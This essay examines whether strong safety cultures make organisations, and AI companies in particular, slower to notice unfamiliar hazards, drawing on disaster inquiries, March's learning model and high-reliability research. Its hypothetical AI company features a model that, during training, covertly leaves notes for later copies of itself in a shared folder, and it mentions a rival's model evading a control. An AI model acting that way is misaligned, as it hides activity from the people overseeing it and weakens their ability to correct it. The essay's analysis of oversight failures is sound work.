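# Do strong safety cultures make AI organisations slower to see new threats?

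## What safety culture, responsiveness and rigidity mean

Safety culture consists of the shared values, beliefs and habits that shape how an organisation's members treat hazards. Managers and regulators in nuclear power, rail, and oil and gas have tried to build it since the late 1980s, and some AI developers now claim to have it. People usually assume that more of it is better. Some also worry that an organisation in which nearly everyone cares about safety gets worse at noticing new kinds of danger or reacting to its competitors.

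Without evidence, it is hard to say whether a strong safety culture makes an organisation slower to see new threats, because its shared beliefs teach people both to be careful and what to be careful about. A refinery crew that has drilled for fire for twenty years will look for ignition sources without a reminder. That habit may also help the crew notice a hazard nobody has drilled for, such as an intruder in the control software. Or the crew may have learned that danger means fire, and overlook the intruder.

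### A term from the Chernobyl inquiry

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its safety advisory group's report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. The term caught on before anyone had defined it. Five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues get, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), widens the definition from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general.

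The difficulty is in the closing phrase. An organisation that gave every issue the attention it warranted could not be slow to see a new threat, almost by definition. But somebody has to judge how significant each issue is, and people judge that with beliefs they picked up from the culture. The psychologist Nick Pidgeon included this in his 1998 definition, one of several listed in *What is safety culture?*, a guide from RSSB, Britain's rail safety body. He defined safety culture as a shared understanding through which people make sense of the world's hazards, and he saw a paradox in that.

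A written safety policy is only one component of safety culture in the IAEA's scheme, alongside resources, management structures and the way individual staff respond. The IAEA held that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. Its advisory group expected every operator to read its list and reply that it already did all this. When the IAEA returned to Chernobyl in 1992, it found that Soviet regulations had contained many of the requirements of a safety culture, but nobody had enforced them. It also found that safety culture had been lacking among the reactor's designers and regulators, as well as in the control room. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, wrote in a foreword for the IAEA (2002) that winning the workforce's commitment mattered as much as engineered safeguards and formal management systems.

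Safety climate, which people often confuse with safety culture, is the set of attitudes to safety that staff report on a questionnaire. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, separates the two with a three-layer model from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein. The outer layer is artefacts that an observer can see, such as documents and procedures. The middle layer is espoused values, the things people say they care about, and it includes climate. The core is basic assumptions, which members hold without noticing. In Guldenmund's account, asking members about these assumptions directly is no use, because they only show up by contrast with another group's. The assumptions don't have to be about safety. For instance, an assumption that senior people are usually right could determine what happens to a warning.

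So an organisation can score well on a climate survey and still be in trouble. Le Coze's *How safety culture can make us think* describes a study by the researcher Stian Antonsen of an offshore platform where questionnaire results were rather good, but a near-catastrophe followed within weeks or months. This is a single case, but survey designers write questions about the hazards they already have in mind, so a high score is weak evidence about any others. By Le Coze's account, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins goes further and wants to drop the phrase "safety culture" and talk instead about how an organisation's whole culture affects safety.

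### Strength, content and rigidity

"Strong safety culture" is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement about whether such cultures slow organisations down probably comes from that ambiguity. In industry usage, "strong" mostly means "good". For example, the IAEA framework for a strong safety culture, as summarised in *Chernobyl*, an article from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, begins by requiring that safety be a clearly recognised value. That requirement describes what the culture values. The sense of "strong" that matters for the question of slowness is how widely and firmly people share norms and values, whatever they are.

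Two plants can have equally strong cultures even if everyone at one believes that the procedures cover the hazards and everyone at the other believes that the procedures have probably missed something. One would expect the two plants to react in opposite ways to an odd instrument reading. The IAEA's account of safety culture includes "an inherently questioning attitude" and the prevention of complacency, so only the second plant has a safety culture on that account. Guldenmund similarly calls "safety" and "culture" an unhappy marriage of words, because people who study culture try to describe it without judging, while nobody is neutral about safety.

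Critics of AI companies sometimes assume that a company's safety culture is strong and criticise what it focuses on. In *Anthropic has bigger problems than Claude's feelings*, published in October 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson argued that Anthropic's preoccupation with the well-being of its AI model Claude was diverting attention from cybersecurity and proper limits. Her claim is opinion, but it can at least be checked against what the company missed.

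Strategic rigidity means continuing with established categories and routines after evidence shows that they no longer fit. Cultures tend somewhat towards rigidity. Guldenmund cites research that found organisational cultures stable for at least five years, which is about as long as Anthropic had existed by 2026, and he notes that habits that once helped a group can stop working and start to harm it. But a stable culture can still be flexible if its stable habit is questioning. Many slow organisations are also not rigid. They may be short of staff, or they may be showing well-calibrated caution, which is restraint that matches the evidence and changes with it.

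### Four places where a response can fail

Responsiveness is how reliably and quickly an organisation detects, interprets, escalates and acts on a signal. Describing these steps at an AI company requires some technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from real systems. A reinforcement-learning environment is a practice setting where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A frontier safety policy is a published document that describes which dangerous capabilities a company watches for and what it promises to do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

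A hypothetical company has a policy that covers biological weapons and cyberattacks. While the company is training a model on coding tasks, the model begins leaving notes for later copies of itself in a shared folder, without being asked.

- **Detect.** The environment scores only the finished code. Nobody opens the folder.
- **Interpret.** An engineer does open it, and takes the notes for a bug in the test set-up.
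- **Escalate.** She suspects something worse, but the incident form offers "biological", "cyber" and "other", and "other" goes to an inbox that no one reads.
- **Act.** The head of safety hears about it, agrees that it is serious, and schedules the fix for after next month's launch.

Narrow shared beliefs would cause the most harm in the middle of that list, where people fit an odd observation into a category they already have. When everyone agrees about the danger but the launch date doesn't change, commercial pressure is the more likely cause. The division is rough, because a company in a hurry also employs fewer people to read folders.

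The years before Chernobyl give a real example of people detecting problems but failing to analyse, share or correct them properly. In 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant pointed to a weakness in the same type of reactor. According to the IAEA, apparently no one analysed the accident thoroughly, and staff at Chernobyl never learned its nature or causes. In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant discovered that inserting the control rods, which are used to shut the reactor down, could add to the nuclear reaction, but no correction followed. The IAEA blamed a deficient safety culture, so the case that gave the field its vocabulary cannot settle what happens in an organisation with a strong one.

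A competitor signal is information from a rival, and it can be commercial or safety-related. A commercial signal is a product or capability advance, such as a rival shipping a better coding model. A safety signal is a disclosed failure, such as a rival reporting that its model evaded a control. A lab can respond quickly to one kind and slowly to the other. It is likely to be slower on safety signals, because lost customers show up in its sales figures, while it can ignore a rival's accident without consequence until a similar one happens in its own lab. Anyone who calls a company "slow to respond to competitors" therefore needs to specify which kind of signal they mean.

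### Which AI companies have a dominant safety ethos?

When people talk about an AI company with a strong safety culture, they usually mean Anthropic. The description began with Anthropic itself. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that the company's founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, say they left to build a safety-first company from the ground up. That is an espoused value, in Schein's terms, and it deserves as much scepticism as any other firm's account of its own motives.

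The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an outside assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence gathered up to June 3 and sorted under 37 indicators in six domains. Anthropic scored highest with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI was second with 2.28, which is a C in the results table but a C+ in one sentence of the text, and Google DeepMind got a C with 2.01. Anthropic led in five domains, and OpenAI led in risk assessment because its testing was broader. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ on existential safety, which means plans for controlling far more capable future systems.

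A lead of less than four tenths of a grade point, when no company scored above a C+, is weak evidence that one company's ethos is dominant. The index also mostly measures policies and disclosures. Two of its 37 indicators directly address culture. One covers risk governance and includes a safety-oriented culture among several items, and the other covers whether employees feel able to report concerns. Other indicators give credit for watermarking AI output, signing the European Union's code of practice, or answering the Future of Life Institute's own survey. The institute concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Its reviewers also found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI and three other companies did not match their whistleblowing policies, the same problem as with the Soviet regulations.

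According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold, and some had made the pause depend on what competitors do. The companies that added this condition have made attention to competitor signals part of their safety policies.

Accounts from people who deal with the companies give more information about culture than the grades do, though they are based on conversations. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with real and visible effort, especially among its technical staff. He also reports that much of the company does not share that culture, and that he has met employees who think all the problems are prosaic and that better operations will be enough to deal with them. He thinks OpenAI's problems are deeper. David Robinson,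 who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that culture was a more basic problem than any specific rule.

Anthropic has faced a similar complaint. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" in a farewell post quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly worries that some recruits now come for the money. Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* repeats that claim from Axios, which cited a single unnamed source.

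Actions that require sacrifice should be better evidence of beliefs than testimony. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses an exchange in which Amodei listed some of these actions, including the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model and very strict filtering of biology questions. An opposing list from the critic Nathan Calvin included the company's retreat from unilateral commitments to slow or stop. But behaviour can result from circumstances as well as beliefs. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples involved considerable sacrifice, but still thinks that in several of them other considerations had forced the company to act.

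Anthropic is therefore the best available candidate for a strong safety culture among AI companies. But a strong culture is one that is widely shared, and these observers dispute that Anthropic's is. If the company missed a new hazard in 2026, the cause could be its safety ethos or the part of the company that never absorbed it.

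## The case that shared safety beliefs narrow attention

If a strong safety culture makes an organisation miss a hazard, it probably does so through its members' shared beliefs about what is dangerous. The British sociologist Barry Turner developed this explanation from the reports of public inquiries. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he compared inquiries into three disasters to see what the organisations had in common beforehand. He found that people inside them had held rigid beliefs and had neglected complaints from outsiders.

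One of the three was the 1966 disaster at Aberfan, where a heap of waste from a coal mine slid down a Welsh mountainside onto a village school, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Many bodies had some part in running or overseeing the mine, including the National Coal Board, the miners' union, the borough council, a commission on mine safety and the government's inspectors. They all believed that mining was dangerous for other reasons and that the heaps, known as tips, were harmless. According to Leadership Reverie (2022), a management blog, there had been several earlier reports of similar slides.

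Aberfan suits the argument because these people knew mining was dangerous, yet did not count tips among its dangers. But confusion over responsibility could also explain the case. When so many bodies share responsibility, each can assume that the tips are someone else's job, whatever people believe about danger.

### Disasters that incubate

Turner went on to study British inquiries from an eleven-year period, and published the result in 1978 as *Man-Made Disasters*. *Barry Turner*, a scholarly review of his work, sets out the sequence he described. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about hazards and takes precautions based on them. During what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs pile up, and people either don't notice them or misread them. Eventually one event sets off the disaster and exposes a gap in defences that everyone had thought secure.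 After the rescue and an inquiry, the organisation revises its beliefs and rules to account for what happened.

This last stage could explain why an organisation that learns from every accident is still surprised by new ones. An inquiry turns a confusing problem into a well-defined one, which people can then add to the list of hazards covered by rules and training. But staff may trust the new list as firmly as they trusted the old one, and the next disaster can develop from a hazard that isn't on it.

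Turner gave several reasons why people miss the signs, and some have little to do with shared beliefs. Information gets lost in complicated situations, strangers wander onto the site, and regulations go out of date. Others fit the argument better. For example, people may fix on a "decoy", a problem that hides a bigger one. A refinery crew busy with a leaking valve might blame it for every odd reading that week, including those caused by an intruder in the control software.

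Turner also thought that being organised inevitably creates some blindness. In a line the review quotes, he wrote that organisations coordinate by persuading decision-makers that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration". A refinery with 500 staff cannot reassess every deadly hazard each morning, and agreeing on what to ignore lets people get on with the work. On this reasoning, a strong culture makes coordination easier but leaves people with more blind spots in common than they would have in a loosely knit organisation.

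A tightly run organisation can also spread mistakes efficiently. Turner argued that an error near the centre spreads through a hierarchy in an orderly way, because the hierarchy exists to pass things on. If head office leaves a hazard off its list, every training course and inspection form will omit it too. He added that powerful groups decide which hazards count. In a company with a strong safety culture, the safety team presumably holds some of that power, so an engineer worried about an unfamiliar hazard has to argue with the people everyone regards as the experts on danger.

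Nick Pidgeon, who completed the second edition of Turner's book after Turner died, applied this idea to safety culture. In a 1998 paper, he argued that culture is a precondition both for safe operations and for overlooking incubating hazards, which he called the paradox of safety culture. The refinery crew so well drilled for fire that they overlook an intruder would be an example.

Pidgeon was especially interested in hazards that decision-makers are unaware of. Being unaware of a hazard is worse than being uncertain about it. An engineer who is unsure whether a pump will fail can look up the failure rate, but one who has never considered that outsiders could reach the control software won't think to check. Pidgeon therefore saw some value in subcultures that disagree with the dominant culture, because they give an organisation several ways to interpret an emerging problem.

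Researchers who follow Turner also discuss possible causes other than shared belief. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, kept his account of errors that build up unseen and conflict with what people believe. But Pidgeon (1997), in *The limits to safety*, also discussed critics who thought that politics, and blame in particular, stops organisations from learning. An engineer who keeps quiet for fear of blame may understand the hazard well. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, divided the ways in which organisations filter out warnings into "epistemic blind spots", denial of risk and structural impediments. Of these, only the blind spots clearly result from what people believe. Tombs (1990) quotes a broader formula of Turner's, that the relevant information does not reach those with the power to act at the right time and in a form they can use. This would include failures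 unrelated to belief, such as a missing telephone line.

The evidence has a more serious problem. Charles Perrow, an accident theorist, complained that accident investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out similar systems that did not. Suppose 100 mining companies believed that tips were harmless, and one of them had a fatal slide. Investigators would find the belief at that company, but could not show that its beliefs were any more rigid than those of the other 99. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers too harshly with hindsight. His cases show how shared beliefs could hide a hazard, but not how often that happens or whether it happens more in organisations with strong cultures.

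### A model of how organisations learn

Because comparison cases are scarce, some researchers simulate an organisation and vary one thing at a time. March (1991) did this with a small computer model in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. He distinguished exploration, or searching and experimenting, from exploitation, or refining what already works. He thought organisations tend to move towards exploitation because its rewards are quicker and more certain. For instance, a safety team with a good test for a known hazard can produce a result every week, while a team looking for unidentified hazards may have no results for a year.

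The simulation has three ingredients:

- **Reality** consists of 30 statements about the world, each of which is either true or false.
- **Individuals**, 50 of them, hold a belief about every statement. They may think that it is true, think that it is false, or have no opinion. The computer assigns these beliefs at random.
- **The organisational code** is the received wisdom that a real organisation keeps in its procedures, norms and rules. It starts with no opinion on anything.

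In each period, wherever the code contains a belief that differs from an individual's own, that person adopts the code's belief with probability p1. March called p1 the rate of socialisation. A high p1 corresponds to a company that gets its recruits to think like everyone else within weeks.

The code also learns from individuals, but only from those who are right about more statements than it is. If most of this better-informed group disagree with the code on a statement, the code switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p2)^k, where p2 is the code's rate of learning and k is the number of people in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who don't. With p2 at 0.5, a margin of one person gives a 50% chance of a switch, and a margin of three gives 87.5%.

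Nobody in the model observes reality directly. People learn only from the code, which changes only in response to them. Both kinds of learning remove differences, so everyone eventually agrees with the code. Learning then stops, and any remaining errors in the code become permanent, because no one knows anything that the code leaves out.

March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings. Faster socialisation brought the organisation to agreement sooner but left it with less knowledge. The best results by far came when the organisational code learned quickly from people who were slow to adopt it.

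### Why fast socialisation lowers final knowledge

An invented example shows how this happens. Five refinery workers each have a view on whether each of four things could cause a disaster, and in fact all four could.

| | Gas leak | Corroded pipe | Contractor's laptop | Software update | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| Ben | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
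| Carla | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Dev | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| Erin | no | yes | no | no | 1 |

For simplicity, suppose the code always adopts the majority view of the people who outscore it. The code starts out blank, so all five people outscore it, and it adopts the majority view in each column. It now lists gas leaks and corroded pipes as dangerous, and laptops and software updates as harmless. It is right about two of the four questions.

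If socialisation is fast, all five workers adopt the manual's answers before its next revision. Ana now recognises that corroded pipes are dangerous, but she has stopped worrying about laptops and software. Ben has learned about gas leaks and dropped the same two worries. Everyone now scores two, as does the manual, and nothing can change from then on, even though two of the workers scored higher on their first day.

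If socialisation is slow, Ana and Ben still hold their original views at the next revision. Each has three correct answers to the manual's two, and no other worker outscores the manual. They both say that laptops and software updates are dangerous, so the manual changes on those two questions. They disagree about gas leaks and corroded pipes, so the manual keeps its answers there. All four of the manual's answers are now correct, which none of the five workers had managed. In time, all five learn those answers.

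Everyone who recognised the new hazards also held a mistaken belief about an old one. In a plant with a strong safety culture, a worker who thinks corroded pipes are harmless is rightly seen as urgently needing training, but the training changes her useful opinions as well as the dangerous one.

The starting beliefs in this example were chosen to make the effect visible. With different starting beliefs, slow socialisation can also end badly, because the code picks up well-informed people's mistakes along with their knowledge. The evidence that faster socialisation generally reduces knowledge, at least within the model, comes from the average over March's repeated runs.

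He also found that an organisation with a mix of fast and slow adopters of the code ended up knowing more than a uniform one with the same average speed. The slow adopters supplied most of the improvement, but the fast adopters got most of the benefit because they were quickest to pick up each correction. Individuals therefore have no obvious reason to adopt the code slowly, and they would have even less in a company where agreeing with the safety team is good for their standing.

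### When people leave and the world changes

In the basic model, the same 50 people stay forever and the truth never changes. March then relaxed both assumptions. He first let each person leave with probability p3 in each period, and replaced those who left with newcomers who had random beliefs. When socialisation was fast, moderate turnover improved the code. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but the code already contained what those people knew, and some newcomers happened to be right where the code was wrong. When socialisation was slow, turnover made the code worse, because people left before the organisation had used what they knew.

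He then let reality change. In one set of runs, each of the 30 statements had a 2% chance of flipping between true and false in every period, or roughly three changes every five periods in total. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then got steadily worse, until it was no more accurate than guessing. Everyone had come to agree, so nobody could notice that reality had changed. If a belief is correct when the organisation stops learning, the chance that it is still correct 50 periods later works out at (1 + 0.96^50)/2, or about 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

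With turnover of 10% per period, the code stayed moderately accurate indefinitely. March pointed out that this depends on whom the organisation hires. His newcomers had random beliefs, and he expected much less benefit from recruits whose beliefs already matched the code. Companies that select people for their commitment to a safety mission may be hiring people much like that. But commitment differs from belief, since two people can care equally about preventing a catastrophe and have quite different ideas about where it will come from. A recruit who doesn't care about safety at all adds a kind of variety that the model doesn't represent.

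The changing-world version is more relevant to an AI company, whose products can acquire new abilities within months. In that version, agreement itself is harmful. In the stable world, fast and slow organisations all end up equally uniform, but the fast ones do worse because they reach agreement before they have learned enough. The stable-world results are therefore about the speed of socialisation, and a strong culture can also develop slowly.

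It isn't clear how much of this applies to real organisations. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, extended the model using March's original program, so other researchers can at least examine how it works. A bigger worry is the assumption that the organisational code learns from the people closest to the truth, although nobody in the model can see the truth. A real company can't easily tell which of its engineers is right about a hazard that has never caused an accident. It might promote the wrong dissenter, or none, so real organisations could learn even less from their dissenters than March's did.

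Other omissions in March's model count against the pessimistic reading. All 30 statements matter equally, and errors do no harm while the organisation is still learning, whereas some errors in a refinery kill people the same day. Taken literally, the results for a stable world favour the slowest socialisation available, but no responsible plant manager would let new staff take years to accept the rule about naked flames. The model also includes no beliefs about the organisation's own ignorance, so its workers can't share the belief that their manual has probably missed something.

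### What people do under threat

March's workers learn at the same steady pace whatever happens, but real people often have to interpret strange information while they are frightened. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that this makes them more rigid. When something threatens an organisation's vital interests, its members take in less information, and through fewer channels, while control moves up the hierarchy into fewer hands. Both changes push the organisation towards its dominant response, the one it has practised most. The researchers thought the same happened to individuals and small groups.

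Staw and his co-authors built this case by reviewing earlier research, including experiments on individuals under stress, and collected no new data. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) complain that later writers portrayed rigidity negatively, although Staw and his co-authors had allowed that it might be functional. When a refinery is on fire, it helps to have one person giving orders and everyone else doing what they have drilled. If the problem is an intruder in the control software, the same habits might lead the crew to respond as if there were a fire. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a later review, similarly concludes that habitual responses sometimes work but are often a poor fit for a large, new and unforeseen threat.

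Together with the accounts of Turner and March, this suggests that a strong safety culture could narrow attention most during an emergency, when people most need to notice an unfamiliar hazard. After years of drills, their dominant response is a safety routine, which they carry out with conviction.

But the theory applies to any organisation under threat, not only to those with strong safety cultures. Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Changes in the work environment for creativity*, describe a threat as an external event or circumstance in which people perceive impending harm to their vital interests, and they applied the theory to a company that was cutting staff. A rival's new product would also fit that description. A company that cares mostly about sales should therefore become rigid when it starts losing customers, and may fall back on shipping faster. Attributing the problem to a safety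 culture would require evidence that its members feel threatened more often, or that their habits are harder to break. More than four decades after the original paper, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still asked researchers to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions.

### Evidence from large firms

The organisational theorist Jesper Sørensen tested part of the argument on real companies in *The Strength of Corporate Culture and the Reliability of Firm Performance* (2002). He started from the common claim that strong cultures help firms because their members behave consistently. He expected firms with strong cultures to be good at incremental change but to struggle when their surroundings became volatile, because of how a strong culture affects what an organisation learns.

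Sørensen studied large public firms in 18 markets. He measured culture strength using ratings from executives at rival firms, who have less reason than a company's own managers to describe its workforce as united. He then looked at the firms' performance from 1979 to 1984, including the average level and variability of their return on invested capital, which is profit relative to the money tied up in the business.

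Firms with stronger cultures had steadier results. An increase of one standard deviation in culture strength went with almost 30% less variance in return on invested capital. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical swing around the average would be about 16% smaller, which is still a substantial difference.

The benefit of a strong culture faded as an industry became more volatile, and it disappeared in volatile industries, where conditions kept changing and the old ways of doing business stopped working. People who worry about strong cultures find this result the most useful, and it fits the simulation reasonably well.

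But Sørensen had also predicted that strong cultures would lower average performance in volatile industries, and he did not find that. Firms with strong cultures lost their advantage in these industries, in that their performance was about as unpredictable as their rivals', but there was no sign that they earned less. This weakens the case, because showing that strong cultures make organisations worse at responding to change would require evidence that these firms did worse than their rivals.

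Steadiness can still be a disadvantage when organisations compete. In a second model in the same paper, March varied the number of rivals an organisation faced and made everyone's performance depend partly on luck. Against a single rival, only a better average mattered. As the number of rivals grew, coming first depended increasingly on having variable results, because somebody in a large field will have an exceptional year.

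Sørensen's figure gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose results follow a bell curve, and a strong culture cuts the variance by 30% without changing the average. The chance of a result that used to be two standard deviations above average falls from about 2.3% to 0.8%. The chance of a result equally far below average falls by the same amount. An organisation that runs a nuclear reactor should welcome this, because it has far more to lose from a very bad year than to gain from a very good one. A company trying to build the best AI model in a crowded field would give up some of its chance of winning.

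There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this study. Sørensen used stock-market volatility to measure how much an industry's conditions were changing, but share prices also move for other reasons, such as interest rates. Steady profits could also produce a strong culture, rather than result from one, by letting a firm keep its staff and traditions. Rival executives may also have assumed that a company with reliable results had a strong culture.

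Most importantly for this question, nobody measured safety. The executives rated how strong a culture was, whatever it valued, so a firm devoted to low prices could score as high as one devoted to preventing accidents. A stable return on capital is also weak evidence that a firm noticed new hazards, since a company can ignore a danger for years without any effect on its profits. An overall rating of strength can't distinguish a company with a shared norm of adapting from one with a shared norm of following the manual.

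### Where a safety ethos should fail

Despite these gaps, the view leads to a prediction that doesn't obviously follow from rival views. If shared safety beliefs narrow attention, an organisation with a strong safety ethos should be good at catching the hazards on its list, and most of those it misses should be unlisted. At an AI company, the nearest thing to such a list is the frontier safety policy, together with the evaluations that staff build around it. If the policy names biological weapons as a danger, staff in a narrow safety culture would catch a model that helps with them, but overlook a model that does something harmful nobody has written a test for.

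The claim that shared safety beliefs narrow attention needs a comparison between organisations with stronger and weaker safety cultures. Every organisation is likely to miss more unlisted hazards than listed ones, which is much of the reason for keeping lists, so a cluster of unlisted misses isn't enough evidence by itself. Suppose that a company with a strong safety culture catches nine out of ten listed hazards and two out of ten unlisted ones, while a company with a weaker culture catches six of the listed hazards and four of the unlisted. The strong culture would then seem to make the company better at catching familiar dangers but worse at catching new ones. If the weaker company instead caught six listed hazards and one unlisted, the company with the strong culture would be better at catching both, even though eight of its nine misses were unlisted hazards.

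If commercial pressure were the main problem, organisations would miss threats on the list of known hazards as well as those outside it. A company in a hurry cuts corners on hazards it knows about, and gradually comes to accept those shortcuts because nothing has yet gone wrong, a process called normalisation of deviance.

Turner's account also predicts how organisations would miss threats. The warning signs would exist before the incident, in a log or a complaint, but staff would have filed them under a familiar heading or treated them as unimportant. The people who saw the danger would often be outsiders or recent arrivals, who haven't yet learned to ignore what everyone else ignores. After the incident, the company would add the hazard to its policy and deal with it competently, but it would then miss a different kind of threat.

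The same split should appear in how companies respond to rivals' failures. When a rival discloses a failure involving a listed hazard, a company with a strong safety culture should react quickly, because its staff already have a name for the problem and a team that works on it. When the failure is of an unfamiliar kind, its staff are more likely to blame the rival's carelessness and leave their own tests unchanged.

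## The case that a strong safety culture sharpens attention

The workers in March's simulation couldn't share a belief that their manual had probably missed something. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations where people apparently did share such a belief. These high-reliability organisations, as the researchers called them, run hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than their complexity would suggest. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group became interested because of a growing number of catastrophes that seemed to have organisational causes. She worked with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, and Karl Weick of the University of Texas soon joined them.

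Their work is the basis for a more hopeful view of strong safety cultures. On this view, a refinery crew that had drilled for fire for twenty years would be more likely than a careless crew to notice an intruder in the control software, provided the drills had also taught them to distrust anything they couldn't explain.

### Rank and skill on an aircraft carrier

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that flight operations at sea had the most extreme conditions and the least stable environment of all the activities the group studied. Carrier work is so complicated that nobody knows every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. The ship also has a steep hierarchy, with clear chains of command and strong means of enforcing them. The researchers expected constant formal orders and salutes, and were surprised by how adaptable the crew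 was.

*Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), by the British psychologist James Reason, summarises what the group saw. Most of the time the crew followed standard procedures, and almost the only decision was which one to apply. But when about 70 of the ship's 90 aircraft were leaving on missions, technical skill counted for more than rank. Senior non-commissioned officers advised commanders, steered lieutenants and intimidated the most junior officers. When the pace dropped, everyone went back to obeying rank.

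Air traffic controllers did something similar when a sudden wind change forced them to reroute aircraft around three major airports, two large military airbases and five smaller airfields. They gathered around the radar screens in small groups, traded advice and compared the traffic with simulations from their training. The most experienced controllers, rather than the supervisors, led the decisions.

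In both places, people investigated even minor errors immediately. They also worried about failures nobody had foreseen, some of which, as La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini put it, "may be beyond imagining".

This is good evidence that disciplined people can be flexible, but weaker evidence that they notice new kinds of hazard. A wind shift can come at an unexpected time, but the controllers had spent long hours training with simulations. The carrier's crew knew roughly what could go wrong when 70 aircraft took off. Neither group faced a danger that was entirely absent from its training.

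### Shared values and local decisions

In *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987), Weick explained how a crew can set aside the chain of command without chaos. He argued that an organisation has to centralise before it can decentralise. Once it has taught everyone to start from the same assumptions and priorities, it can let people decide for themselves, because their decisions will still fit together. Rules can coordinate people too, but somebody has to check that everyone follows them, and they're little help in an emergency without precedent.

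Suppose an intruder takes control of a refinery valve, and the night-shift operator sees it opening and closing although nobody is touching the controls. If the plant relies on rules, she looks for a matching procedure, finds none, and waits for the day manager. If the plant has a strong culture, in which staff widely and firmly believe that an unexplained reading is reason enough to shut down, she shuts her unit down at 3 a.m., and the operator of the next unit does the same without waiting for orders. She responds to the intruder even though she learned nothing about intruders from the culture.

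Weick also wanted teams to be varied. He thought that hazardous technology can go wrong in more ways than its operators can imagine, and that people with different specialties and experience will together see more than a group of similar people. This variety is compatible with teaching everyone the same assumptions if people agree about what to do with a warning but differ in what they know and look for.

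Real organisations may find this hard to achieve, especially if they recruit people for their commitment to a mission. As a partial remedy, Weick encouraged people who run hazardous systems to tell each other stories about near misses, because they can't learn much by trial and error when an error could be fatal. He added that engineers, at least as a stereotype, are "smart people who don't talk".

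### Five habits and the steps they protect

Twelve years later, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, described what people in these organisations do from moment to moment and called it collective mindfulness. Ellis, in *Weick's understanding of mindfulness*, lists its five habits as preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience and deference to expertise. Each helps with at least one of the four steps of responsiveness. The hypothetical AI company whose model left notes in a shared folder for later copies of itself had trouble with all four steps.

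Preoccupation with failure helps with detection because people treat small errors and near misses as information about the whole system, even when the result was fine. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary published by Finland's transport agency, describes a chronic worry that ongoing work already contains analytical errors. With this habit, somebody at the AI company would have opened the folder even though the finished code had scored well. Sensitivity to operations, which means keeping close track of front-line work, also helps. Managers with this habit would sometimes read the raw training logs as well as the weekly summary.

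Reluctance to simplify helps with interpretation, and it most directly answers Turner's account of how organisations overlook danger. An engineer who thought the notes were a bug would have to say what else they could be, and what she would expect to find in each case.

Deference to expertise helps with escalation, because the decision goes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The engineer could ring the person who built the training environment, who would have the authority to stop the run, even if the incident form had no category for the problem. Commitment to resilience helps with action. The company would practise containing and recovering from problems that nobody predicted, so it would know how to pause a training run at short notice.

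But a company that knows how to pause may still be unwilling to. None of the five habits clearly prevents a head of safety from putting off a fix until after the launch, although a company that had rehearsed a pause might find a real one less alarming.

The habits also take a lot of staff time. Suppose a company's staff notice 2,000 anomalies a month, of which two matter, and each takes an hour to check. Checking them all would occupy about 12 people full time, and most of those people would go months without finding anything. An organisation could sincerely believe in being preoccupied with failure and still not hire enough people to do the checks.

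### Getting people to report

Reason was more interested in how information travels. He thought that people in an organisation without accidents gradually forget to be afraid, and that the best way to stay wary is to keep collecting the right data. He described an "informed culture", where the people who manage and operate a system have current knowledge of everything that affects its safety, and considered it much the same as a safety culture.

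An informed culture has several parts that depend on each other. It needs a reporting culture, in which people admit their errors and near misses. They won't do that without a just culture, in which they trust that they won't be punished for honest mistakes but know that they will be for recklessness. It also needs a flexible culture, which Reason illustrated with the carrier, and a learning culture, in which managers draw the right conclusions and make major changes when necessary.

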